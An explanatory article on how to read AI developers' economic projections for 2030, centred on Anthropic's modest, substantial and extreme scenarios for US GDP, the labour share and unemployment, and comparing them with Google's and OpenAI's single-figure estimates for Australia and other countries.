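# AI Developers' Scenarios for GDP Growth and the Labour Share by 2030, and How to Judge Them

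## What an economic scenario is, and the terms it uses

An economic scenario is a calculation of what would happen to an economy's output, wages and jobs under a set of assumptions, for example that by 2030 AI does a tenth of the work people do today. Governments and central banks have long used scenarios to think through oil shocks and banking crises, and AI developers now publish their own. The most detailed is *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), by economists at the Anthropic Institute, which is part of the company that makes the AI model Claude. The paper calculates what the US economy might look like in 2030 under three sets of assumptions about AI.

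Almost all the results are percentages, but some are percentages of output on a hypothetical path for the economy, some of last year's output, and some of national income. Most of the terms below help distinguish between these.

### Output: levels, growth rates and the no-AI path

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the finished goods and services a country produces in a period. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) calculates it by adding consumer spending, investment by businesses and others, government spending, and exports, then subtracting imports. The level of US GDP now exceeds $30 trillion a year. News reports more often give a growth rate, such as the 2.9 percent rise in GDP from 2017 to 2018 reported in BEA's *GDP Education* (2020).

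Comparisons over time need "real" GDP, from which statisticians have removed the effect of rising prices. In an example from the St. Louis Fed's *What Is GDP, and Why Is It Important?*, GDP goes from $20 trillion to $22 trillion, but some of the apparent 10 percent growth is probably just inflation. BEA reports quarterly growth at an annual rate, which is the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a full year. So when BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) gives growth of 4.3 percent, output rose by about 1.1 percent in those three months. The second quarter's annual rate was 2.2 percent. Scenarios usually report growth over twelve months, which varies much less from quarter to quarter.

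To measure AI's effect, a scenario needs a no-AI path, which is the course the economy is assumed to take without AI. Suppose an economy produces 100 today and would grow by 2 percent a year without AI. With AI it grows faster, and the extra growth increases over time.

| Year | Output without AI | Output with AI | Growth in the year, with AI | Gap to the no-AI path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | | 0 |
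| 1 | 102.0 | 103.4 | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 104.0 | 107.0 | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| 3 | 106.1 | 111.3 | 4.0% | 4.9% |
| 4 | 108.2 | 116.9 | 5.0% | 8.0% |

In year 4, output is 16.9 percent above its starting level, 8 percent above its no-AI path and 5 percent above the previous year. The 8 percent is roughly the sum of four years' extra growth (1.4, 1.5, 2 and 3 points), so it is a poor guide to how fast the economy is growing now. If AI stopped improving and growth fell back to 2 percent in year 5, output would stay 8 percent above the no-AI path indefinitely. If growth stayed at 5 percent, the gap would reach about 11 percent a year later.

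Nobody can observe the no-AI path. Korinek and colleagues assume GDP growth of 2 percent a year along it, made up of 0.33 percent more workers and 1.67 percent more output per worker. They can stipulate this path within the scenario, but anyone comparing the scenario with real data has to estimate it, and the measured effect of AI depends on that estimate. If an economist thought the invented economy would have grown by 2.5 percent a year without AI, the same GDP of 116.9 in year 4 would imply an AI effect of 5.9 percent rather than 8 percent.

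### The labour share, and why it has several values

Every dollar of output is also a dollar of somebody's income. The labour share is the part of that income that goes to workers, in wages and in benefits such as health insurance and pensions. The rest is the capital share. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the public guide to the scenarios, puts the split at about 60 cents of each dollar for workers and 40 for capital.

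The labour share falls whenever output per hour grows faster than inflation-adjusted pay per hour, so it can fall even while pay is rising. If output rises 8 percent and the labour share falls from 60 to 57 percent, workers as a group still earn 2.6 percent more. The share also doesn't measure differences in pay among workers, since a chief executive's salary and a cleaner's both count as labour income.

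Korinek and colleagues enter the 60 percent labour share as a "conventional value" and cite no data series for it. The convention has a long history. In 1939 John Maynard Keynes called the stability of labour's share "one of the most surprising, yet best-established, facts" in economic statistics, a remark that opens *Estimating the US labor share*, an account by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) of its methods. The US share was indeed stable for decades. BLS (2016) describes its own series as steady at about 62 percent from 1950 to 2001, and *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), from the New York Fed's research blog Liberty Street Economics, puts the share at around 63 percent. The BLS series fell below 60 percent for the first time in 2005, and BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts it at 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began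 in 1947.

The Penn World Table, an academic database that covers whole economies, puts the US labour share at 60.6 percent in 2020 and 56.8 percent in 2023, according to FRED's *Share of Labour Compensation in GDP at Current National Prices*. These figures differ from the BLS ones partly because the BLS series leaves out government, non-profit institutions, households and farms, and so covers only about 76 percent of GDP. Adding government and non-profits would raise the share.

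The income of the self-employed is harder to divide between labour and capital. A restaurant owner who also cooks earns a single sum, partly pay for the cooking and partly a return on the ovens, and no tax form separates the two. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, Jared Bernstein, writing as econjared, recalls that his meager income as a self-employed musician felt like earnings rather than profit, but a law or medical practice is less clear. BLS assumes that the self-employed earn the same hourly pay as employees and counts the rest of their income as capital income. This assumption can fail badly. For 17 quarters between 1981 and 1987, it put the labour income of the self-employed above their total income, which implies a negative return on their capital. *Accounting for the self-employed in labour share estimates*, published by the OECD, instead matches each self-employed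 American to employees of the same sex, age group, industry and education. That alone raises the US labour share by 2.5 percentage points.

The choice affects the trend as well as the level. According to the 2016 BLS account, at least a third and possibly half of the fall in the headline series came from its treatment of the self-employed, and the rest was real. Tax law has also affected the measured trend. Since a 1986 reform, many business owners have moved to legal forms known as pass-throughs, in which their earnings are counted as profit rather than salary. *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share* (Smith, Yagan and colleagues, 2022) attributes one-third of the fall in the corporate labour share between 1978 and 2017 to this shift.

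Net output is gross output minus depreciation, the cost of replacing buildings, machines and software as they wear out. In *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, written for the Tax Foundation, a think tank, DiSalvo and York calculate that depreciation made up nearly 17 cents of every dollar of gross income in the second quarter of 2026. Employees' pay made up 50.4 cents, and the income of the self-employed and partnerships 6.7 cents. They argue that net income is the better measure, and by their version of it employees get 68.3 percent. But they also subtract taxes on production and corporate profits while counting pay before workers' income tax, which makes labour's share look larger. Subtracting only depreciation gives employees about 61 percent.

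| Measure | Latest reading | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| BLS headline series | 53.0% (3rd quarter 2026) | Non-farm business only; gross; self-employed at employees' hourly pay |
| Penn World Table, via FRED | 56.8% (2023) | Whole economy; share of GDP |
| Employees plus all self-employed income, from the figures of DiSalvo and York | 57.1% (2nd quarter 2026) | Whole economy; gross |
| Employees only, DiSalvo and York | 68.3% (2nd quarter 2026) | Income after depreciation, production taxes and corporate taxes |

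Anthropic's 60 percent is a gross measure of the labour share. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, capital is worth about 3.5 years of output and loses 5 percent of its value a year. So of the 40 cents of each dollar of output that go to capital, about 17 only replace what has worn out, much as in the national accounts. Net of this depreciation, the model's labour share would be about 73 percent. As a gross measure, 60 percent looks a little high for 2026, since the share for the whole economy is only 57 percent even when all self-employed income is counted as pay.

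This matters less for reading the scenarios than it might seem, as long as one compares changes and not levels. In Anthropic's middle scenario, the labour share falls from 60 to about 56 percent. That four-point fall should be compared with the movement of any one official series from now on. Comparing the scenario's level with the official 53.0 percent would wrongly suggest that the economy had already passed the scenario's endpoint.

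### Total factor productivity and capital deepening

An economy can produce more per worker because each worker has more equipment, or because it gets more out of the workers and equipment it already has. The first is capital deepening. The second is growth in total factor productivity (TFP). Economists separate them with a simple piece of accounting:

growth of output = labour share × growth of labour + capital share × growth of capital + growth of TFP

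Go back to year 4 of the invented economy, with output 8 percent above its no-AI path. Say the number of workers is the same as on that path, but firms have built data centres and machines, so that the capital stock is 12.5 percent larger. With a capital share of 40 percent, the extra capital accounts for 0.4 × 12.5 = 5 points of the gain. The remaining 3 points are TFP. (For changes this big the sum is only approximate, and economists use logarithms to tidy it up.)

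Someone had to pay for the extra capital behind 5 points of the gain and will expect a return on it. The other 3 points came without additional inputs, at least of the kind the accounts include. TFP is a residual, which means that nobody measures it directly and that it includes whatever the other terms miss, such as errors in counting hours or machines.

Labour productivity, the figure in most headlines, is output per hour worked, and it reflects both TFP and capital deepening. In the example, it rises by the full 8 percent if hours per worker stay the same. A rise in labour productivity therefore does not show by itself whether AI has made work more efficient or firms have bought a lot of equipment. Both also contribute to ordinary growth. On Anthropic's no-AI path, TFP grows by 1 percent a year, and capital deepening supplies the other 0.67 percentage points of growth in output per worker.

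### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Most economic models of AI break jobs into tasks and treat AI's effect on each one separately. Anthropic's guide illustrates this with a nurse, using tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. AI cannot bathe a patient, so that task is unchanged. It can help the nurse draft discharge instructions or plan the care schedule for a shift. This is augmentation, which means a person still does the task but does it faster or better. AI may also chart vital signs or order the ward's supplies with no nurse involved, which is automation. New tasks can also appear, such as checking how well an AI system has ranked incoming patients by urgency.

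Suppose a nurse spends five hours of a ten-hour shift on bedside care, which AI does not change. Another three hours go to planning and writing, which AI assistance cuts to two. The last two hours go to charting and ordering, which AI takes over entirely. The same work now takes seven hours of the nurse's time. The hospital could use the other three to treat more patients, give nurses new duties or employ fewer of them, and the technology alone does not determine which.

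The two kinds of use also differ in who receives the income. The hospital still pays a nurse when AI augments a task, but when AI automates it, the hospital pays for software and computing instead, so income that used to count as labour's now counts as capital's. A scenario therefore has to specify how much of AI's use is automation, as well as how much AI people use.

Tasks are easier to classify than occupations. Korinek and colleagues divide all workers into those in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work, about 62 percent of employment), which AI affects directly, and everyone else, whom it does not. Nurses count as healthcare practitioners, which puts them in the cognitive group. But Anthropic's guide lists nurse and electrician among the less exposed jobs that displaced programmers might move into. Both classifications are defensible because nursing mixes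 cognitive tasks with other kinds, but in a model with only two groups, all nurses have to go in one of them.

### Scenario, conditional forecast, forecast

Korinek and colleagues write that their scenarios "are not predictions", and they attach no probabilities to them. How much this protects the scenarios from criticism depends on what kind of statement a reader takes a scenario to be. An example of a scenario is that AI performs 12 percent of the economy's work in 2030 and GDP is 8 percent higher than it would have been without AI.

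As a scenario, this means only that the second half follows from the first under the stated equations. It can be wrong if there is a slip in the calculation or the assumptions contradict one another, but not merely because AI turns out to perform 3 percent of the work. A critic can still object that the assumptions were too far-fetched to be worth working through, or that the equations leave out something important. Anthropic reports that economists who read a draft raised both objections. Some thought the most extreme scenario "better read as a thought experiment", and several pointed to missing mechanisms, such as the demand created by building data centres.

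A conditional forecast goes further by claiming that, in the real economy, GDP will be about 8 percent higher if AI comes to perform 12 percent of the work. The forecast is wrong if AI reaches that share and GDP is not about 8 percent higher. If AI never reaches that share, the forecast can't be tested.

A forecast is a claim about the future with no "if" attached, such as a 70 percent chance that US GDP grows by more than 4 percent in 2029. A single miss is only weak evidence against a forecast, since events given a 70 percent chance should fail to happen three times in ten. Judging a forecaster therefore takes a long record. A forecast also has to concern something people will be able to observe, such as growth in 2029. Nobody can observe the gap between GDP and the path it would have followed without AI, so anyone forecasting that gap must also explain how to estimate the path.

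In practice authors switch between these. Korinek and colleagues say they are not predicting, but they conclude that the share of tasks AI can do, its adoption and its productivity gains are all measurable, and that "those data will tell us which scenario we are in". That treats the model as a conditional forecast, which is a stronger claim than the disclaimer suggests, and a more useful one, because it could turn out to be wrong. If all three measures matched a scenario's assumptions but GDP and the labour share did not follow as the model projected, the model would most likely be wrong, rather than the assumptions about the pace of AI.

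## What AI developers project for 2030

Korinek and colleagues model three scenarios, which they call modest, substantial and extreme. All three start from the US economy of mid-2026 and use the same equations. The scenarios differ in how much work AI can do by 2030, how widely people use it, how much more productive it makes the work, and how disruptive it is for workers.

### The three scenarios

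| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP against the no-AI path | 0 | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP in 2025 prices | $33.6tn | $34.1tn | $36.3tn | $44.4tn |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations, against the no-AI path | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
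| Wages in all other occupations, against the no-AI path | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The dollar figure for the no-AI path comes from a chart by Brown (2026) in the Axios news article *How AI might reshape the economy*. Everything else is from the paper and its public guide.

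The growth row covers only the last twelve months, when growth is fastest. In the extreme scenario, GDP ends up about 40 percent above its mid-2026 level. That is an average of roughly 10 percent a year, and growth reaches 15.4 percent only at the end. In the substantial scenario, growth averages a little over 4 percent a year. This is presumably why Anthropic tells the public that the economy in that scenario grows at twice its normal rate, although the 5.4 percent growth in the last twelve months is nearly three times the normal rate.

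The modest scenario's total gain equals about ten extra months of ordinary growth. In the substantial scenario's final year, growth exceeds the 4.7 percent that the US economy reached in the best year of the 1990s dot-com boom. The extreme scenario has no precedent in US history. In that scenario, cognitive workers earn slightly less in 2030 than in mid-2026, and workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, so nearly all of the gain goes to capital.

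Some press coverage led with the last column alone. Ferreira's headline, *Anthropic says AI can boost U.S. GDP by 32%* (2026), presents the extreme result as the company's view of what AI can do, and Euronews' *Anthropic says AI could bring both 15% growth and mass unemployment* (2026) takes both its headline claims from the same scenario. The "could" in the second headline is defensible, since Korinek and colleagues write that today "none of the three can be ruled out". But they assign no probabilities to the scenarios, and an outcome that cannot be ruled out may have a 2 percent or a 50 percent chance.

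Anton Korinek, Charles Jones, Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory wrote the paper, using Claude as a research and writing assistant. McCrory is Anthropic's head of economics, but the authors state that their views are not necessarily the company's. Jones developed the kind of growth model that the paper's treatment of new ideas is based on.

Anthropic's researchers also list what their model leaves out, and the omissions don't all bias the results in the same direction. Demand is probably the biggest omission that makes the extreme scenario look too good. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* that the model calculates GDP from what the economy can produce, regardless of whether anyone can afford to buy it. If nearly a fifth of cognitive workers lost their jobs, they would spend less, and the shops and builders they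 used to pay would lay off people too. Including this effect would raise unemployment in the extreme scenario and probably lower GDP. The model also omits recessions, financial crises and catastrophes caused by AI, and Brown adds political obstacles such as opposition to data centres.

Other omissions make the effects too small. The authors assume no rapid progress in robotics, so AI never takes over physical work, and this is largely why they stop at 2030. More than one outside reviewer told Anthropic that the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Some reviewers thought the modest scenario understates what the data already show, while others doubted that occupations exposed to AI will shrink at all.

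### Work that AI can do and work that it does

Three different percentages describe AI's role in each scenario, and they are easy to mix up. For example, AI may be able to review all of a law firm's contracts while the firm uses it on 40% of them, and contract review is only a small part of all the work people do. The paper's inputs include all three.

| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
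|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cognitive work AI can do | 22% | 32% | 48% | 80% |
| Share of cognitive work AI does | 2% | 6% | 19% | 48% |
| Share of all labour tasks AI does | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |

Korinek and colleagues assume that by 2030 AI can affect 20, 30 or 50 percent of all labour tasks. The affected tasks are all cognitive, and cognitive work makes up 62.4 percent of the total, so dividing by 0.624 gives the first row. They also assume that people use AI on 20, 40 or 60 percent of the work it can affect, which gives the other two rows.

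"Does" here includes work that a person does with AI's help. The authors assume that AI works alone in 50, 75 or 90 percent of the cases where people use it. AI working alone therefore accounts for about 3, 14 or 43 percent of cognitive work.

The public descriptions blur these distinctions. For the extreme scenario, Anthropic writes that AI is more productive than humans at the "vast majority" of knowledge-work tasks and "does nearly all of them autonomously". Nolan says almost the same. In the model, people still do slightly more than half of knowledge work without any AI in 2030, but a reader of these descriptions would naturally conclude that they had more or less stopped doing it. "Nearly all" is accurate only for the share of AI's own work that it does alone, which is 90 percent. Brown avoids the problem by reporting the last row, in which AI does 4 percent, 12 percent or nearly a third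 of tasks, depending on the scenario.

A new model that passes a hard test is evidence about the first row only, so it can't show by itself which scenario is coming true. If AI became as capable as in the extreme scenario, but people used it as little as in the modest one, it would do 50 × 0.2 = 10 percent of labour tasks, which is less than in the substantial scenario. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who leads the Anthropic Institute, seems to expect something like this. He told the US broadcaster NPR that AI would keep improving very fast but spread through the economy "more slowly" than most people assume, as Nolan reports. None of the three published scenarios combines high capability with low use, because the two rise together from one scenario to the next. Readers can enter that combination in the scenario explorer, an online version of the model.

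### Opportunity figures from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI

Other AI developers have mostly published or commissioned a single estimate of how much money AI could add to one country's economy. Australia is a good place to compare these estimates because Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have each published or commissioned one for it.

Google's latest projection is an A$240 billion "economic dividend" for Australia from AI. Lovett (2026) announced it in July in *Building Australia's Future*, a post on Google's blog, and credited the work to Public First, a British consultancy. Lovett writes that AI adoption can raise Australia's annual labour productivity growth to 1.6 percent over 2025–2035. That is a modest claim, since US output per worker grows by 1.67 percent a year on Anthropic's no-AI path.

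Public First's *Hong Kong Economic Opportunity Report 2026 Methodology Note* (2026) sets out the method for another report in Google's Asia-Pacific series. Public First starts from a US database of about 800 occupations and has language models rate how far AI could automate or assist each kind of work activity. It weights the ratings by employment and pay to estimate the gain in labour productivity. It then converts that gain into extra output, assuming that capital intensity stays constant. Where the calculation needs a labour share, Public First takes one from existing statistics, so the results can't show labour's share falling. The estimate of new jobs adds up jobs in the AI industry, in data centres and chips, and in new businesses that use AI, but doesn't subtract jobs lost.

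In a Google report on the Philippines, workers share in the gains, with wages rising by about 6 percent according to Newsbytes.PH. But with a fixed labour share, higher productivity raises pay almost automatically. Anthropic's scenarios differ most on whether this would happen in reality.

The Australian work comes closest to a bad outcome in its scenario of slow adoption. Public First warns that the benefits could shrink by more than a quarter if the gap in workers' use of AI persists. That would still leave up to A$180 billion, so the downside in this scenario is a smaller gain, and nobody is worse off than without AI.

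OpenAI's *AI in Australia* (2025), a policy paper written with the Canberra consultancy Mandala and published in July 2025, puts AI's contribution at A$115 billion a year by 2030, or about A$3,925 per person. OpenAI took the figure from a 2023 report by Microsoft and the Tech Council of Australia on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Of the total, A$80 billion comes from higher productivity, A$25 billion from better products and services, and A$10 billion from businesses and jobs that AI creates. The total is about 4 percent of Australia's current GDP, roughly midway between Anthropic's modest and substantial scenarios. OpenAI writes in one heading that AI adoption "could unlock" the money, and in the next sentence that AI "is forecast to contribute" it. The breakdown does not show how workers and owners of capital would share the gains.

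Three months later, a consultant, Shahar Merom, estimated a higher gain of up to A$142 billion a year by 2030 in a report funded by OpenAI, according to Information Age. (Information Age's publisher, the Australian Computer Society, sat on the report's steering committee.) Watson (2025), in *AI set to boost Australia's economy by up to AUD $142 billion*, describes the report as having three scenarios. Faster adoption adds A$112 billion and a home-grown AI industry a further A$18 billion, which leaves about A$12 billion for the third. These are parts of one total, and Australia could have all three gains at once, whereas at most one of Anthropic's scenarios can happen.

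Single figures are also hard to compare over time. Google's *AI to drive $280 billion in growth for Australia* (2024) put the benefits for businesses in 2030 at A$280 billion. A year later, Google's *How AI Can Unlock New Opportunities for Australians* (2025) gave A$240 billion in "economic value", and the 2026 figure is the same. AI improved enormously over those two years, so the lower estimate may reflect a change in what Google was measuring. Without a stated baseline and a fixed definition, one can't tell whether that happened or Google's consultants became more cautious.

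A 2023 Google report put the gain to the UK from AI at £400 billion by 2030, which Bdaily's *Artificial intelligence to boost UK economy by £400bn* (2023) describes as equivalent to annual growth of 2.6 percent. If the £400 billion is a yearly sum, it was about 15 percent of British GDP at the time, nearly twice the effect in Anthropic's substantial scenario. Bdaily notes that the estimate leaves out AI's impact on some jobs and businesses. OpenAI's *Japan Economic Blueprint* cites "independent analyses" that put the gain at up to 16 percent of Japan's GDP. In Anthropic's model, gains of this size come with large shifts of income from labour to capital and of workers between occupations, but the British and Japanese figures give no indication that such shifts are possible.

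A single figure is also hard to prove wrong. "AI could add A$240 billion" means roughly that it will if people adopt AI as they should, so if the money never arrives, the shortfall can be blamed on poor adoption. A range doesn't help much if it is narrow. The consultancy EY has upside and downside scenarios for Australia, but they only make AI's productivity gains 10 percent larger or smaller than in its baseline. Anthropic's extreme scenario has 20 times the GDP effect of its modest one. That range is too wide to plan around, but it better reflects how much economists disagree.

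### Growth rates named by company leaders and staff

People at Anthropic have given their own growth figures, most of them far above the modest and substantial scenarios. Chief executive Dario Amodei has given several, and the best known is from February 2026, when Amodei told the *New York Times* that AI could push growth to something like 10 to 15 percent a year. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, cite this as typical of predictions by AI insiders, and point out that Anthropic's model reaches double digits only in its extreme scenario. Some reviewers of the paper presenting the model wanted to relabel that scenario a thought experiment.

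At Davos in January 2026, Amodei described a possible future with 5 to 10 percent growth and 10 percent unemployment, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Government Should Help Ensure AI's Economic Upside Is Shared*. He had earlier described a scenario with 10 percent growth and up to 20 percent unemployment, possibly within one to five years, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO predicts 20% unemployment from AI*.

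These pairs fit the company's model badly. In the substantial scenario, growth of 5.4 percent goes with unemployment of only 4.6 percent. Unemployment reaches 11.9 percent in the extreme scenario, but growth is then above 15 percent. Korinek and colleagues don't report unemployment as high as 20 percent in any of the three scenarios. Even when they assume that cognitive wages barely adjust, which eliminates the most jobs, unemployment in the extreme scenario is 15.2 percent. Either Amodei had in mind an AI that displaces workers faster than in the extreme scenario, or he expects the labour market to cope worse than it does in the model. The second is plausible, because the model doesn't include a fall in spending when people lose their jobs.

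Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, has advised people to start "pricing in economic doublings" for the 2030s. Moll and Imas take this to mean growth of 100 percent a year, but in the quoted words Douglas doesn't say how long each doubling would take. The economy doubles every four and a half years at the extreme scenario's final pace, so it could double twice in the 2030s without further acceleration. Even on this milder reading, Douglas is telling people to plan for the extreme scenario.

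Anthropic's economists are more cautious in public. In July 2026 McCrory published an essay arguing that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*, saw a sharp tension between the essay and Amodei's warnings. The two are compatible, since McCrory was writing about the present and Amodei about the next few years, but someone who heard only McCrory would get a very different idea of what Anthropic expects than someone who heard only Amodei.

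The scenarios have also started to circulate as forecasts. In October 2026 Clark spoke at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank in Bangkok. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Warns AI Could Transform US Economy by 2030* reports that Clark cited a US GDP of about $44 trillion by 2030, and calls this the company's "internal forecast". The number comes from the extreme scenario, and the scenarios were public. EconoTimes doesn't quote Clark directly, so "forecast" may be the outlet's own word. Its article doesn't mention the other two scenarios. It also describes the increase as nearly 50 percent, from $30 trillion. The scenario's $44.4 trillion is 40 percent above the paper's mid-2026 level and 32 percent above its no-AI path, and only the 32 percent is the effect of AI.

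### The companies' interest in the results

All these companies earn more if governments, customers and investors believe that AI will transform the economy. At the time of Clark's speech, Anthropic was preparing a share sale that could value it at up to $2 trillion, according to EconoTimes. That valuation is easier to defend if there is a serious possibility that GDP will be a third higher by 2030.

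OpenAI and Google mostly ask governments to help people adopt AI. OpenAI's Australian paper includes a ten-point plan with tax incentives for businesses adopting AI and investment in data centres. Mumbrella's *OpenAI calls on Canberra for tax breaks in AI economic blueprint* reports that OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, met policymakers in Canberra just before the paper's release. A critique published by the University of Sydney (2025) called the evidence for the A$115 billion estimate thin and pointed to OpenAI's commercial interest in shaping Australian regulation. Google distances itself more from its estimates. A disclaimer in Public First's *About the Research* states that Google does not endorse the estimates in the 2025 Australian report and that readers should not take them as definitive forecasts. Google nevertheless put the A$240 billion estimate first among the findings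 on its blog.

By comparison, Anthropic's scenarios would be unusual advertising, since few companies would publicise a calculation in which their product puts 18 percent of office workers and professionals out of work. But warnings also make a product look powerful, so reporting harms doesn't show that Anthropic has the size of the effects right. Moll and Imas list motivated reasoning among the possible causes of insiders' high growth expectations. Their main explanation is that people in AI companies see rapid change around them and assume that the rest of the economy works the same way.

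Anthropic also has policy aims, which it says the model will inform. Its June 2026 economic policy framework (Anthropic, 2026) calls for better government statistics on AI, modernised unemployment insurance, and investment accounts for all Americans, which equity in AI companies could help to fund. If unemployment reached around 10 percent, Anthropic would support rules that slow the displacement of workers, provided they applied to every firm. Unemployment passes that level in the extreme scenario, but the model includes no policy response, so the scenario assumes that governments do not adopt the measures Anthropic recommends.

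Outsiders can check more of Anthropic's work than of the opportunity reports. Korinek and colleagues print their equations and a table of inputs, each with a source or the words "scenario assumptions". Readers can therefore work out that people still do half of cognitive work without AI in the extreme scenario, even if the publicity suggests otherwise. Someone who thinks companies will adopt AI half as fast can enter that in the explorer and see the result. OpenAI provides nothing comparable for its A$115 billion figure, and readers who doubt it have to go back to another company's 2023 report.

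Anthropic also sent a draft to 18 outside economists. They included Daron Acemoglu, whose own estimate of AI's effect is slightly below the modest scenario, and Ben Moll, who co-wrote the essay against double-digit growth. Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions, but their comments changed the model. Several reviewers noted that AI may raise the return to capital, and that wages in the most affected occupations may fall behind the rest. Anthropic added both mechanisms, neither of which makes the projections more favourable to workers.

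The model's openness helps readers check its calculations much more than its inputs. Anyone can verify that GDP rises by 8.3 percent if AI does 12 percent of labour tasks with the assumed gains, but no equation shows that 12 percent is more likely than 3. The authors chose all the 2030 values for AI's reach, use and gain per task. Their estimate of how much work AI affects today comes from records of how people use Claude, and Anthropic concedes in its policy framework that data from one company "cannot tell the whole story". Users of the explorer can also change only what is already in the model, such as how fast AI spreads, so they can't add a recession.

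## How the model turns assumptions about AI into growth

Korinek and colleagues calculate GDP in 2030 from how much work AI does, how much cheaper it makes that work, and how much extra capital the economy builds in response. The cost savings raise total factor productivity (TFP). In the substantial scenario, TFP rises by only about 3 percent, and most of the 8.3 percent gain in GDP comes from the extra capital.

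### The five inputs

Korinek and colleagues describe AI's effect on production with five numbers.

| Input | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected tasks (share of all labour tasks on which AI can help or take over) | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion (how often people use AI on those tasks) | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per task (fall in cost, in logarithms) | 0.30, 0.35 or 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
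| Automation share (part of AI's work that it does outright) | as in 2030 | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Reinstatement (new tasks for workers per task automated) | as in 2030 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The model multiplies affected tasks by diffusion to get AI's share of all labour tasks, and uses neither input separately, so GDP depends as much on how often people use AI as on how much it can do. Anton Korinek likewise said in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that an AI that can do "amazing things" has no economic impact if nobody uses it.

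The model is meant to weight each task by the pay people earned for it before AI. But it caps the share of tasks AI can affect at 62.4 percent, which is the share of workers in cognitive occupations. Those occupations pay better than average, so they account for more than 62.4 percent of total pay, and AI could eventually affect somewhat more of the economy than the model allows.

The gain per task is in logarithms, which are easier to add up when changes are large. A gain of 0.30 means the cost of a task falls by 26 percent, a gain of 0.45 means it falls by 36 percent, and a gain of 0.80 means it falls by 55 percent. At 0.80, the same money therefore buys 2.2 times as much of the work.

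All three scenarios start with the same affected tasks and diffusion but different gains per task. In mid-2026, AI cuts the cost of a task by 36 percent in the extreme scenario and by 26 percent in the modest one. The automation share and reinstatement also differ from the start. The scenarios therefore make different assumptions about the present as well as the future, so better measurements of AI at work could count against one of them well before 2030.

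### Hulten's theorem and the gain in TFP

Suppose an economy spends $2 of every $100 on reviewing contracts, and AI makes that work 10 percent cheaper. The economy can spend the 20 cents saved on something else, so it gets about 0.2 percent more out of the same workers and machines. The economist Charles Hulten showed in 1978 that, for a small improvement in any one activity, the whole economy's TFP rises by the activity's share of spending times the percentage fall in its cost. Workers and machines may then move to other activities, but in an efficient economy that adds almost nothing, because an extra hour of work was already worth about the same everywhere.

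Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied a version of this theorem to AI, and Korinek and colleagues do the same. In the substantial scenario, labour's tasks make up 60 percent of spending, AI affects 30 percent of them, people use it in 40 percent of those cases, and each use saves 0.45:

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

So TFP in 2030 is about 3 percent higher than it would be without AI. The same calculation gives 0.7 percent in the modest scenario. The automation share doesn't affect the result because, by assumption, the cost of a task falls by the same amount whether AI does the task alone or helps a worker do it.

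The result depends on four numbers, and one of them, the gain per task, changes over time. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) puts a rising gain into the same formula. In its experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, each year of progress in the leading models cut the time a task took by another 8 percent. If that continued for a decade, the formula would give about 20 percent more productivity. In logarithms, 8 percent a year is a gain of about 0.083, which is close to the 0.10 a year in Anthropic's extreme scenario and about three times the 0.028 in the substantial one. The comparison suggests that the extreme scenario's rising gain per task is less implausible than its GDP figure, although time saved on a few kinds of office work isn't the same as cost saved across the economy.

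### Weak links

Hulten's multiplication treats each task's share of spending as fixed, which is fine for small changes. But when a task becomes much cheaper, its share changes. Whether it rises or falls depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people switch to whatever has become cheaper. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5. If a task becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to other tasks, people use only about 0.5 percent more of it relative to the others.

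With an elasticity of 0.5, halving the relative price of a contract review would lead firms to buy about 41 percent more reviews but spend 29 percent less on them. More of the economy's spending then goes to tasks that AI has not made cheaper, such as building the factory the contract covers. These tasks are the weak links that limit what AI can add. Suppose AI did 30 percent of all labour tasks at no cost, the share in the extreme scenario. Hulten's formula would give an infinite gain in TFP, whereas with the same elasticity of 0.5 the gain would be 49 percent.

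Weak links matter much less at the gain per task that Korinek and colleagues assume. For the extreme scenario, Hulten's formula gives a TFP gain of 0.144, or 15.5 percent, and the more exact calculation gives 13.4 percent. In the substantial scenario, the two results differ by a few tenths of a percentage point.

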